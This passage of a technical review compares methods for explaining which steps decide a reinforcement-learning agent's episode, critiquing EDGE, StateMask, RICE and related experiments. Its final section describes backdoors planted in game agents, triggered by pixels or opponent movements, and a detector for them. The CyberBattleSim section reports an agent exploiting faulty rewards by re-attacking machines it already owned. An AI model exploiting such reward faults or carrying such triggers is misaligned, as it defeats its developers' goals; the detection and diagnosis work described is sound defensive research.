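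Guo and colleagues didn't apply the rule to the MuJoCo games, where an action is a vector of 17 continuous numbers, so there is no natural least probable action. This is a more likely obstacle than the one they give, which is that PPO, the algorithm that trained those agents, produces policies that output an action instead of probabilities. PPO also trains agents that choose among a few actions by probability, including the Pong agent in *StateMask*.

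### EDGE tested again

Three of EDGE's four authors also worked on *StateMask*, which finds critical steps by randomising actions while a second network trains. *StateMask* uses EDGE as a baseline and repeats the random-action test with 10%, 20% and 30% of an episode's steps. Ten percent of a 200-step episode is 20 steps, so the first two columns are roughly comparable.

| Game | EDGE paper, 20 steps | *StateMask*, 10% | *StateMask*, 20% | *StateMask*, 30% |
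| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | −64.0 | −63.0 | −65.7 | −71.1 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −29.3 | −2.6 | −6.9 | −11.7 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −33.4 | −10.5 | −28.5 | −37.3 |

The Pong result holds up well, especially since the agent was new and trained with a different algorithm. But in You-Shall-Not-Pass, most of EDGE's effect disappeared, even though the agents came from the same public collection as before. Even with twice as many steps, the win rate fell by less than a quarter as much as in the original experiment.

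In the *StateMask* experiments on the same game, randomising actions at the 20% of steps with the highest values lowered the runner's win rate by 55.1 points, while randomising them at the steps EDGE chose lowered it by 6.9. In Pong, with 10% of steps randomised, choosing steps by value lowered the win rate by 0.4 points, less than EDGE's choice did.

Cheng and colleagues attribute EDGE's poor results in their experiments to its model's limited capacity and to errors in predicting the return. That doesn't explain why EDGE did so much better in the earlier You-Shall-Not-Pass experiment. One possible reason is that Cheng and colleagues ranked EDGE's steps by the absolute value of their weights, whereas the EDGE paper takes the highest weights. Padding may also have contributed. If many games end well before step 200, random actions at late positions have no effect. Publishing the 20 positions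 from each experiment would help to settle this.

### Comparing with random steps and unchanged replays

None of the EDGE paper's tables compares its method with choosing steps at random. The AIRS experiments did include random selection, which AIRS beat only narrowly in the random-network task. The RICE experiments also included it, and the networks that select steps scored higher than random selection in every application tested.

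*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran a similar check in six environments. It compared an undisturbed agent with one that took random actions at the states a selector had named, and with one that took random actions at the same number of randomly chosen states. Random actions at the named states made the agent fail more often in all six environments.

Comparing the named steps with an equal number of random steps isn't quite fair if the named steps are consecutive. Suppose a Pong game has one stretch of 10 steps in which the agent has to get to the ball. If the investigator scatters 30 random actions over 200 steps, on average only 1.5 of them fall in that stretch, and the agent can probably correct for them. A block of 30 steps could cover the whole stretch. The randomly chosen steps should therefore come in runs of the same lengths as the named steps, as in the AIRS driving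 task.

Replays need a second comparison if the agent or the environment behaves randomly. Suppose that from the start of the named run, the agent wins 80% of the time if it plays normally and 50% of the time after random actions. The random actions cost it 30 percentage points. The replay test gives a different picture, because it compares each new result with the recorded one:

| Recorded result | Replays that change with random actions | Replays that change without them |
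| --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 50% | 20% |
| Loss | 50% | 80% |

When the recorded episode is a loss, half of the replays end differently, which counts in the explanation's favor even though more of them would have ended differently without the random actions. Guo and colleagues' description of the test doesn't include replays without random actions. Adding them would give the right answer, because the win rates in the two kinds of replay differ by 30 points whether the recorded episode was a win or a loss.

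*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives the conditions for such a comparison with language agents. If replay restores the situation before a decision, running a branch for each of two choices can identify the average difference between them. Using the same random numbers for later events in both branches can make the comparison less noisy. But those events must still have the correct probabilities in each branch, and their random numbers must be independent of the draw that produced the recorded action.

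Replaying recorded actions may not restore the original situation. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) replayed a language agent's calls to simulated apps. Two reconstructions used identical arguments but ended up with different database contents when their random-number generators were in different states. The contents matched once the researchers aligned the generators. Both repetitions gave this result, but they came from a single source case. The same risk exists in a game with random events or an opponent. If the blocker in You-Shall-Not-Pass moves differently during the replay, the runner's recorded actions lead to a different situation before the test starts.

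Returning to the same state may be impossible outside a simulator. Cheng and colleagues note this limitation in *RICE*, where they restore the simulator directly to the chosen state.

*RetraQ* (2026) shows how a fuller set of replays could work, though it uses them to train a model that guides robots. It replays an episode with the same random seed up to a chosen state, starts several branches with different next actions, and lets the unchanged policy finish each one. In one set of simulated tasks, it does this every 12 steps. An investigator who did the same for a game could compare the steps named by a return predictor with the rest of the episode and find important steps that the predictor had missed.

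In *RetraQ*'s experiment with a real robot that has to put a plug into a socket, the researchers kept 270 of the 300 recorded attempts. They dropped attempts in which an operator had stepped in, because the policy hadn't produced the actions that followed.

### What kind of mistake to test

A random action is often a mistake the agent would never make. Random forces on a humanoid runner's joints might make it fall at almost any point, and a random steering command can put a car off the road. A large drop in return then shows that the agent has to act sensibly at that step, which may be true of most steps.

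*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) restricts the replacement to legal actions. In its driving task, it chooses at random among feasible actions such as accelerating, braking and changing lanes, excluding manoeuvres that are invalid or would cause a collision. This makes the test milder, but the result depends on which manoeuvres the researchers exclude.

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) asks how much harm a small error could do. It calls a state critical if some disturbance of the action, within a fixed limit, makes the task much more likely to fail. A second network, $\mu_\theta$, learns to find the most harmful disturbance:

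$$\delta_\theta(s) = \epsilon \odot \tanh\big(\mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps each number between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ sets the largest permitted error for each part of the action.

The two definitions can rank the same steps differently. When a robot plugs something in, a random movement may ruin the attempt both while it carries the plug across the table and while it lines the plug up with the socket, but an error of two millimetres matters only while it lines the plug up. Testing small errors is more useful for finding where a competent agent is likely to go wrong. However, this test measures the worst case, so a state can count as critical because of one precise error that the agent hardly ever makes.

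## Finding critical steps by intervention instead of prediction

An investigator who can run the agent can use random actions to find critical steps as well as to check them. StateMask (Cheng et al., 2023) trains a second network, called the mask, that either keeps the agent's action at each step or replaces it with a random one. The mask is trained to randomise many steps without changing the agent's expected return, and the steps it does not randomise count as critical.

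### How the mask is trained

The mask reads the state $s$ and outputs the probability $m(s)$ of replacing the agent's action. The importance of the step is $1 - m(s)$. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the agent's expected return and $\eta(\pi_m)$ the expected return of the masked agent. The mask solves

$$\min_m \; \big| \eta(\pi_m) - \eta(\pi) \big| \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}[m(s)] \ge c$$

Because the agent's policy stays fixed, it is part of the mask's environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the mask. The second condition, the sparsity constraint, requires random actions in at least a share $c$ of steps. Without it, a mask that never randomises anything would be a perfect solution.

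A simple algorithm would raise the masked agent's return whenever it is too low and lower it whenever it is too high, but it could overshoot again and again. Cheng and colleagues restrict each update instead. Suppose that the agent's expected return is 0.8 and the masked agent's is 0.6. Any new value between 0.6 and 1.0 is at least as close to 0.8 as the old one. In general, the update is safe if

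$$\eta(\pi_{\rm old}) \;\le\; \eta(\pi_{\rm new}) \;\le\; 2\,\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_{\rm old})$$

The algorithm has to estimate $\eta(\pi_{\rm new})$ from games played with the old mask. An earlier result bounds the error of this estimate by a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new masks' outputs in any state. By the monotonicity theorem, the gap between the masked agent and the original can't grow if both inequalities hold even when the estimate is off by the full bound.

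The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap reaches zero, and it covers only masked agents that do no better than the original. If the masked agent's return were 0.9, the new value would have to be at least 0.9 and at most 0.7, which is impossible. The algorithm can switch to lowering the return in this case, but the guarantee no longer applies. The software also replaces the largest KL divergence with an average and then with PPO's clipping rule, so it follows the theorem only approximately.

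The software implements the sparsity constraint as a bonus for randomising, with weight $w$. Cheng and colleagues set $w$ to 0 in five of their ten games, including You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend, so nothing in the training rewards random actions in those games. The mask presumably still learns something because it starts out randomising many steps and stops only where this lowers reward, but its scores at steps where randomising does no harm may depend on how it was initialised. In Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, varying $w$ from 0 to 0.01 made little difference to fidelity.

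### What a mask would find in the invented games

In the key-and-lamp game, the mask can randomise the agent's action at step 3 without lowering the expected return, so StateMask wouldn't wrongly identify the lamp as a cause. It wouldn't randomise the door step, because an agent that acts randomly there sometimes fails to try the door. But it could randomise step 1. The agent takes the key in half of its games, as would one that chooses at random, so the expected return stays at 0.5. StateMask could therefore rate step 1 as unimportant, even though that step decides every game.

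This happens because the objective compares averages over many games, while the investigator wants to know what decided a single game. The problem is smaller for agents that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

In the game with two chances to score, a mask works better than testing one step at a time. If the agent always takes both chances, randomising only one doesn't change the return, so the single-step test finds no critical steps. The mask is trained on all steps together and can't randomise both chances, because the agent would then miss both in a quarter of its games. It therefore has to leave one unrandomised, but either will do, so a second training run could select the other.

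### Results in ten environments

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two methods based on value functions. Value-max ranks states by $V(s)$. LazyMDP ranks them by the lazy gap, $\max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_a[Q(s,a)]$, which measures how much better the best action is than an average one. In the key game, Value-max misses step 1. If the average treats all actions as equally likely, the lazy gap is 0.5 at both step 1 and the door, so LazyMDP would find both steps.

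In the replay test, StateMask had the highest fidelity score in all ten games, whether the explanation included 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the steps. For the test with random actions in new games, the table shows exactly how much the result changed when the agent acted randomly at 10% of steps.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
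| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −10.5 | −24.6 | −28.3 | −28.4 |
| StarCraft II (strategy game) | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.3 | −8.1 | −4.4 | −17.2 |
| Breakthrough (board game) | −6.5 | −18.0 | −18.9 | −88.7 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| CartPole (return) | −79.0 | −4.9 | −0.5 | −127.8 |
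| Pendulum (return) | −58.8 | −255.8 | −135.2 | −570.8 |

The first eight rows give percentage points of the win rate. In the table, StateMask reduced performance the most in every game, with a very large lead in Breakthrough and almost none in Kick-And-Defend. In Connect 4 and StarCraft II, its lead over the next-best method is smaller than the standard deviation over three runs. With 30% of steps randomised, Value-max equalled StateMask in You-Shall-Not-Pass and was 0.2 points ahead in Kick-And-Defend, and all four methods lowered the StarCraft II agent's win rate by 97 points. These results contradict Cheng and colleagues' claim that StateMask's attack is the strongest at every setting.

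EDGE came last in seven of the ten games and second in the other three. This doesn't fit well with the EDGE paper's finding that steps with high values make poor explanations. Of the five games tested in that paper, Value-max beat EDGE in three (You-Shall-Not-Pass, Kick-And-Defend and Pendulum) at 10, 20 and 30% of steps in the new comparison. EDGE stayed ahead in CartPole. In Pong, EDGE was far ahead at 10%, but at 30% the agent lost 70.1 points with Value-max and 71.1 with EDGE.

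The jump in Pong may occur because values are highest after the ball has passed the opponent's paddle. The agent has won the point by then, so random actions can't hurt it, and only a longer list includes the moments when it has to hit the ball. Cheng and colleagues describe a different weakness of value functions, which tend to give neighbouring states similar values and so don't separate important steps from unimportant ones.

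The test suits StateMask because the mask learns from the effects of random actions, which the test also measures. This isn't a flaw if the investigator wants to know where the agent must not act randomly, but the test doesn't show how StateMask would perform with smaller, more realistic mistakes.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether masking preserved the agents' expected returns. The relative change ranged from 0.00% in CartPole to 14.98% in DouDizhu and averaged 5.17%. A small change is impressive only if the mask randomised many actions, and they plot how many it randomised for just two games.

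In a survey of 41 participants, most of whom knew something about explainable reinforcement learning, 71% preferred StateMask's explanation of a nearly optimal Kick-And-Defend agent to those of the three other methods, and 59% preferred its explanation of a weaker agent. The participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so these results don't show that StateMask's explanations were correct.

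### The criticism of EDGE

Cheng and colleagues make three criticisms of EDGE. The first is that its model can't handle long episodes, and they take its low fidelity in DouDizhu and StarCraft II as confirmation. The table doesn't show fidelity falling with episode length. EDGE had almost no effect in Tic-Tac-Toe, where the first player makes at most five moves, and did comparatively well in CartPole, where a good agent can last hundreds of steps. In StarCraft II it was only two points behind LazyMDP. EDGE's constant weights, which suit only events at fixed positions, are a more likely cause of its low fidelity than episode length.

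Their second complaint is that errors in the predicted return carry over to the explanation. This is true in principle, but EDGE predicted 99.2% of results correctly in You-Shall-Not-Pass in its own paper, and the steps it chose in that game still hardly mattered in the new test. Cheng and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the EDGE models they fitted, which may have been less accurate.

Cheng and colleagues' third complaint, that EDGE's efficiency is limited because it needs a separate model for each new episode, is wrong. According to the EDGE paper, an investigator trains one model per agent and then explains an episode in a few thousandths of a second. The supplement to the StateMask paper also describes EDGE as a global method with negligible explanation time. StateMask needs one trained network per agent too, so neither method has an advantage in this respect.

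### Simpler masks and several agents

In RICE (2024), Cheng and colleagues replace StateMask's objective with a simpler one. The mask maximises the masked agent's return plus a bonus $\alpha$ for every randomised step:

$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, a_t^m$$

Here $a_t^m$ is 1 if the mask randomises step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Roughly, a step counts as critical if a random action there would lower the return by more than $\alpha$. The mask can then be trained with standard PPO. Training took about 17% less time than with StateMask on average, and the fidelity scores were similar in all eight applications, including four simulated robots, a driving task and the defence of a computer network.

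The change assumes that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own policy in any state. This assumption fails for an agent in the key game that always takes the key but then walks away from the door. A random action at the door would sometimes open it, so RICE's mask would randomise this step and rate it as unimportant, although it is the step where the agent fails. StateMask would not randomise this step, because doing so would raise the return above the agent's 0.

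The RICE paper defends the assumption by pointing out that a trained agent performs much better than a random one. This is true over whole games but may not hold in every state, and RICE is meant for agents that are stuck making mistakes. Cheng and colleagues warn about this in the StateMask paper. They tested a return-maximising mask on four half-trained or weaker agents, and it had lower fidelity than StateMask. In Breakthrough, it changed the agent's return by 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for StateMask, because the masked agent played better than the original.

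RICE also allows a rare comparison between a mask and a return predictor on the same task. It aims to improve an agent by continuing its training from critical states, and Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing these states for four simulated robots.

| Robot | Before | Random states | Integrated gradients | AIRS | RICE's mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,653 | 3,654 | 3,664 |
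| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,972 | 3,976 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.99 | −2.89 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,133 | 2,134 | 2,139 |

The mask produced the largest improvement for every robot, and AIRS the second largest. But randomly chosen states produced 86 to 94% of the mask's improvement, so the explanation contributed little. It contributed much more in the driving task, where the score rose from 10.3 to 11.7 with random states and to 17.0 with the mask. AIRS wasn't part of that comparison.

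*MAGIC-MASK* extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time and tell each other which states their masks have already explored. Its central loss for the mask is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\mathbb{E}[m] - \tau\big)^2, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

This loss contains no reward. A mask that outputs 0.5 in every state minimises it without singling out any state. Identifying critical steps therefore depends on the additional terms, which the paper describes inconsistently. The agents also train together with their masks, so the comparison with other methods partly compares different agents.

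The results reported for MAGIC-MASK are hard to rely on. In Pong, random actions at the steps each method identified as critical lowered the reward by 15.1% for MAGIC-MASK, 13.1% for EDGE and 12.4% for StateMask. EDGE also beat StateMask in the other three games of the main table, contrary to most of the StateMask paper's results. The four baselines have exactly the same KL divergences in all four games, which is unlikely for real measurements. According to the paper, a larger drop in reward means a better explanation, but its text praises MAGIC-MASK for having the smallest drop, while its table shows the largest.

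### Masking the recording instead of the agent

Liu and colleagues also train a mask, but they apply it to recorded video. Their return predictor $G$ learns to predict an episode's return from its frames. A second network, the detector, gives each frame a number $m_t$ between 0 and 1, and multiplying a frame by a number close to 0 hides it. For an episode with frames $s$ and return $y$, the detector minimises

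$$\lambda_s\, \mathcal{L}_G\big(G(s \circ m),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda_r \sum_t |m_t| \;-\; \lambda_v\, \mathcal{L}_G\big(G(s \circ (1-m)),\, y\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the prediction error and $\circ$ multiplies each frame by its number. The first term requires the visible frames to be enough to predict the return. The second keeps their number small. The third reverses the mask and rewards the detector if the remaining frames predict the return badly. The two networks train in alternation, and afterwards the detector can mark critical frames in a new video without the predictor.

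The third term matters when the result can be predicted from any of several frames. Suppose a video of the key game shows the agent picking up the key. With the first two terms, the detector could keep either the key or the lamp. The third term makes it keep both, because leaving either in the remaining frames would still allow a correct prediction. This removes an arbitrary choice but marks the lamp as critical, which no intervention on the agent would do.

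In the grid world with the locked door, the first term alone reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 69%. The second and third terms without the first reached 74%, and the full method improved on the first term alone by 16%. In Pong, attacks guided by the detector were 18.6% more effective than attacks guided by EDGE, so the steps that a recording-based method selects can matter to the agent's performance. However, no game could produce the masked videos, and Liu and colleagues rely on the predictor to generalise from complete episodes to incomplete ones.

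### Explaining how a stated condition came about

Someone may want to explain an outcome other than return, such as why a car ended up in the left lane. History eXplanation based on Predicates (HXP) is a method for identifying which actions helped to make a yes-or-no condition $d$ true at the end of an episode. HXP and its backward variant complete the group of four works that Saulières lists as identifying important elements within a sequence.

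Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, define the importance of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{imp}(s,a) = P_k(d \mid s, a) - \operatorname*{avg}_{a' \ne a} P_k(d \mid s, a')$$

where $P_k(d \mid s, a)$ is the probability that $d$ is true $k$ steps after the action if the agent then follows its policy. The score lies between −1 and 1. Take an agent in the key game that always takes the key and tries the door, and let $d$ be "the door is open". Taking the key scores $1 - 0 = 1$, trying the door also scores 1, and the action at the lamp scores 0. These are the right answers, including the one for step 1 that StateMask could miss. But HXP changes one action at a time, so in the game with two chances it gives both a score of 0 if the agent always takes both.

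The method handles only deterministic policies, and it needs the environment's transition probabilities, not just a simulator. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the horizon. If every action can lead to three states, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ possible continuations over 40 steps. Sampling some of them gives approximate scores.

The backward variant avoids sampling by looking at a few steps at a time. Saulières and colleagues illustrate it with a man who works, shops, watches television, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and isn't hungry at the end. Among the last four activities, eating matters most. The method then finds which features of his situation before eating were sufficient, namely that he was hungry and had a full fridge. These features become the new condition, and among the four activities before eating, shopping matters most. The explanation is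 that he shopped and then ate.

The chain is easier to follow than a list of step weights because it shows what each action was for. However, the number of sufficient combinations of features can grow exponentially with the size of the state, which rules out the exact method for inputs such as the 6,400 pixels of a Pong screen unless someone first reduces them to a few features. Computing just one combination instead tends to make the new condition too specific.

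### Recordings or live access

| Method | What it needs besides the episode to be explained |
| --- | --- |
| EDGE, AIRS | Recorded episodes with returns |
| Liu and colleagues | Recorded videos with returns |
| Value-max | The agent's value function |
| LazyMDP | The agent's $Q$ function |
| HXP | Answers from the policy, transition probabilities |
| StateMask, RICE | Answers from the policy, an environment to play in |

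Cheng and colleagues don't need access to the agent's internals, but at every step of training they have to query it for an action and run the environment to see what follows. They first ran 500 games to estimate each agent's normal return. Training the mask then took 20 million steps in each of the two MuJoCo games and 80 million in StarCraft II. In the RICE experiments, training StateMask took from 26 minutes for HalfCheetah to more than 30 hours for driving.

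Most of this has to happen in a simulator, because it would be too dangerous to let a real car steer at random for millions of steps. Cheng and colleagues reply that developers of safety-critical agents usually build a simulator anyway. But an outside investigator may not have access to it, and a simulator can differ from the real environment in the respect that caused an accident. If the developer has since replaced the agent, the investigator may have only recordings of the old one.

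Using an existing value function takes little compute, but many agents don't have the one needed. In four of the games, the agents provided no $Q$ function, so Cheng and colleagues had to approximate it, which made LazyMDP much slower than StateMask.

An investigator with both recordings and a simulator could use a return predictor to shortlist steps and then test only those. If the shortlist has ten steps, and the investigator replays the episode from each of them 50 times with random actions and 50 times without, the test takes 1,000 partial games. If a training step is one move, the mask's 20 million training steps correspond to 100,000 games of 200 moves. The shortlist therefore takes less computation for explaining fewer than about 100 episodes, while a trained mask can explain any number with little extra computation. The replays would show that the lamp is a false lead, but they couldn't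 identify a critical step that the predictor had left off the list.

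## Uses in repair, reward debugging and monitoring

A list of critical steps gives a developer places to try to improve the agent. Guo and colleagues used EDGE's list to patch agents without retraining them:

1. They collected games that the agent had lost and found the five consecutive steps that mattered most in each.
2. They replayed each game ten times with random actions at those steps.
3. When a replay ended in a win, they stored its random actions in a look-up table, along with the states where the agent took them.
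4. In new games, the agent takes the stored action if the current state is in the table, and otherwise follows its own policy.

In the key-and-lamp game, a random action at step 1 takes the key half the time. Ten replays of a lost game would almost certainly include a win, and the patched agent would then always take the key. If the search randomized the action at the lamp step instead, every replay would end in a loss and the table would stay empty. So the search can reveal that a step predicts the result without affecting it, as long as replays are deterministic. If each replay of a lost game has a 20% chance of ending in a win even when the random actions have no effect, ten replays will include at least one win 89% of the time.

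### How much patching helped

The table gives the change in win rate in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The p-value compares EDGE with the best other method in the same row.

| Game | Replays per lost game | EDGE | Best other method | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 10 | +2.75 | +1.89 (RUDDER) | 0.29 |
| Pong | 20 | +4.84 | +4.48 (RUDDER) | 0.37 |
| Pong | 30 | +0.80 | +3.28 (RUDDER) | 0.96 |
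| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10 | +2.91 | +1.76 (RUDDER) | 0.005 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 20 | +3.01 | +1.66 (RUDDER) | 0.03 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30 | +2.79 | +1.42 (rationale net) | 0.002 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10 | +1.21 | +1.21 (rationale net) | 0.49 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 20 | +4.02 | +3.21 (gradient method) | 0.01 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 30 | +3.92 | +3.57 (rationale net) | 0.15 |

Using more replays improves results at first and then worsens them, though the decline is large only in Pong. Guo and colleagues explain that the same state can occur in games the agent would lose and in games it would win, so a bigger table prevents more losses but also more wins.

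Some of these differences may be noise. According to the supplement, the gradient method found no winning replay in Pong, so its look-up table was empty and its results were zero. But the printed results are −1.13, −1.91 and −2.38. If the table was empty, the patched agent was identical to the original, and its win rate moved by one or two points by chance. Several of EDGE's gains are about that size. None of the comparisons includes a search at randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

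The patch may also apply too rarely to have a larger effect. In games with continuous states, a state matches a table entry only if the absolute differences between their numbers add up to less than 0.0001. A state in the two MuJoCo games has 380 numbers, so a match has to be nearly exact.

For Pong, Guo and colleagues also tried using the stored action only 14% of the time. This halved the damage from the rationale net's table, from −3.66 to −1.77 points, but it also halved EDGE's gain, to 1.28. Training the policy network to imitate the stored actions hardly worked, because the network often forgot what it had learned.

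Yu and colleagues had more success with retraining. They continued to train a driving agent on the steps that AIRS scored highest, and the share of test drives that reached the destination without a collision rose from 80% to 100%, measured across 500 drives. They don't report a comparison with the same amount of training on other steps. In the RICE driving experiments, continuing to train from critical states helped much more than continuing from random ones, so the choice of steps may have mattered in the AIRS experiment too.

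They also patched the dishonest cryptocurrency miner by hand. They took the five states that AIRS selected most often and, in each, made the agent take a random action other than its usual choice. The average reward rose for two states (by 0.187 and 0.271) and fell for the other three, by as much as 0.443. Patching both helpful states together raised the average reward by 0.301. AIRS's scores are absolute values, so they couldn't have distinguished the two helpful states from the other three.

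### Hiding the opponent at critical steps

The largest improvement in the EDGE paper comes from changing what the agent sees. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an adversarial blocker can beat the runner by deliberately falling, which somehow makes the runner fall too. Guo and colleagues fitted EDGE to the runner's games against this blocker. In a game the runner lost, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps where the blocker was falling. It gave the same kind of behaviour lower weights in a game the runner won.

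"EDGE: Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies" concludes that the runner loses because it pays attention to the blocker's fall. The weights can't support this, because they don't measure the runner's attention. The difference between the two games also comes from EDGE's separate rows of weights for wins and losses. But an experiment can test the hypothesis by hiding the blocker at those steps, which should help the runner if seeing the blocker causes the losses.

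The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points with EDGE's steps, compared with 25.4 with the rationale net's, 25.1 with attention's, 12.7 with the gradient method's and 8.5 with RUDDER's. The comparisons with EDGE all have p-values below 0.01. This result is better evidence for a claim about what the agent sees than a random-action test would be.

The experiment doesn't show that the timing had to be precise. A runner that never saw this blocker might do as well or better, but Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also don't report how the partly blind runner performs against an ordinary blocker, whose movements it needs to see. A developer would want both results before using this as a defence.

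### Two faults in CyberBattleSim's rewards

AIRS helped to find mistakes in the reward function. In the company-network task, which runs on Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator, an agent starts from one infected machine and tries to take over the rest. The agent earns a reward for each machine it captures and a bonus for taking over the whole network.

In one failed episode, the agent kept attacking machines it already owned instead of looking for new ones. AIRS gave the highest score to a step in the middle of the episode, which puzzled Yu and colleagues. When they ran the replay test on that step, randomising only the next action, the agent took over the entire network.

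They traced this behaviour to two faults:

- The simulator didn't add the cost of time to the total reward, so wasted moves cost the agent nothing.
- An attack from one owned machine on another could earn a reward.

Suppose each such attack earned 10 points (an invented figure) and the agent had 50 steps left. It could collect 500 points without finding anything new, as much as it would earn for finding five new machines in the simulator's chain network, at 100 points each. The bonus for the whole network is 5,000 points, but an agent that rarely reaches it during training may learn to repeat the attacks instead.

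To test the diagnosis, Yu and colleagues corrected the rewards, trained new agents and measured how often each took over the network in 500 runs.

| Reward function | Chain network | Random network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| No reward for attacking owned machines | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

In the chain network, either correction removes nearly all the failures. In the random network, only the time penalty makes a clear difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that the second correction alone lowered success there by making rewards rarer, but a two-point drop over 500 runs could be due to chance. Microsoft acknowledged the reports and labelled them as enhancements to the simulator.

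AIRS identified a step worth replaying, but people recognised the pointless attacks and found the faults in the reward function. Listing the reward after each action might have revealed, without a return predictor, that the agent was rewarded for attacking machines it already controlled. The missing time penalty would have been harder to spot in such a list because no entry would look wrong. Retraining the agents tested the conclusion about these faults directly, so it doesn't depend on AIRS's scores being faithful or unique.

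### A study with 30 people

EDGE's examples look plausible. In the winning game of Pong that Guo and colleagues show, the high weights fall on the time steps when the agent hits the ball. In the losing game, they fall on the last few steps, when it misses. But EDGE highlights the same time steps in every winning game, and a few pictures aren't enough to tell how often the agent hits the ball at those steps.

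Guo and colleagues recruited 30 people. Ten had never heard of explanations for reinforcement learning, and four had published on the subject. Their first task was to tell a well-trained You-Shall-Not-Pass agent from one that had overfitted to a single opponent. Fifteen people saw EDGE's explanations, and the other fifteen saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an observation that most influence the agent's action.

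Eleven people identified the better agent with EDGE, and ten did so with saliency maps. The paper's p-value of 0.456 comes from comparing how many people both chose correctly and found the explanation helpful, which was seven with EDGE and five with saliency maps. Applying the same test to 11 and 10 instead gives a p-value of about 0.69. Neither comparison shows a clear difference. Nobody did the task without explanations, so the study also can't show whether either kind helped.

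In the second task, all 30 people saw both kinds of explanation for the same agent's games and chose the one that better helped them understand why it won or lost. Twenty-one chose EDGE. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.008, but this is the probability that 22 or more people would choose EDGE if everyone chose at random. Including the observed count of 21 gives a p-value of 0.021, or 0.043 for a two-sided test, so the preference is still significant at the usual 0.05 level.

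This preference is unsurprising, because saliency maps explain single actions and the question was about the result of a game. Explanations from RUDDER or an attention network would have been a closer comparison. The study also relied on participants' reports of what they found helpful and did not test whether they had understood the games correctly.

### EDGE's Gaussian process as an alarm

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an agent. The agent plays normally until a trigger appears, such as a patch of pixels or a particular movement by an opponent, and then plays to lose. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, use EDGE's Gaussian process to detect this during a game. (Junfeng Guo wrote this paper; Wenbo Guo led the work on EDGE.)

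They fit the model to 20,000 episodes from an environment without triggers. The alarm then ignores the step weights and uses the variance of the Gaussian process at the current step $x$:

$$U(x) = k(x,x) - k_{xZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1} k_{Zx} + k_{xZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1} \Sigma K_{ZZ}^{-1} k_{Zx}$$

Here $k_{xZ}$ contains the covariances between the step and the inducing points, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the learned values at those points. In the earlier example with one inducing point, if the value there has a variance of 0.1, $U$ is 0.10 at that point, 0.67 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3. A high score means that the model has learned little about similar steps, whether or not the step affects the return.

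EDGE's kernel also needs an episode embedding, which comes from the last step and so isn't available during a game. Guo and Huang therefore build pseudo trajectories. If the game has reached step 57 of 200, they join its first 57 steps to steps 58 to 200 of a recorded episode, and repeat this with other recorded episodes. Each pseudo trajectory gives a variance for step 57. The final score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of these variances. With 64 pseudo trajectories, it excludes the 16 lowest and 16 highest variances.

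Only the episode embedding varies across the 64 pseudo trajectories. The step embedding stays the same because the recurrent network reads forwards and the past doesn't change. The combined games may be impossible, with the ball jumping across the screen between steps 57 and 58, but averaging at least prevents one odd ending from determining the score. Detection got worse with fewer than 64 pseudo trajectories.

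Guo and Huang measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares PolicyGuard with two earlier defences. In a "hard-coded" attack, the trigger switches the agent to a separate losing policy, so the attacker doesn't have to train the backdoor into the original policy.

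| Attack | PolicyGuard | SHINE | STRIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel trigger, 3 games | 0.856 | 0.819 | 0.900 |
| Opponent's movements, 4 games | 0.859 | 0.796 | not applicable |
| Hard-coded, pixel trigger | 0.868 | 0.826 | 0.482 |
| Hard-coded, opponent's movements | 0.878 | 0.810 | not applicable |

STRIP detects trained pixel backdoors better than PolicyGuard does, but it needs the agent's action probabilities and fails against hard-coded backdoors. SHINE has to wait for the episode to end. PolicyGuard needs only the states and actions so far, which makes its results more useful than its modest lead over SHINE suggests.

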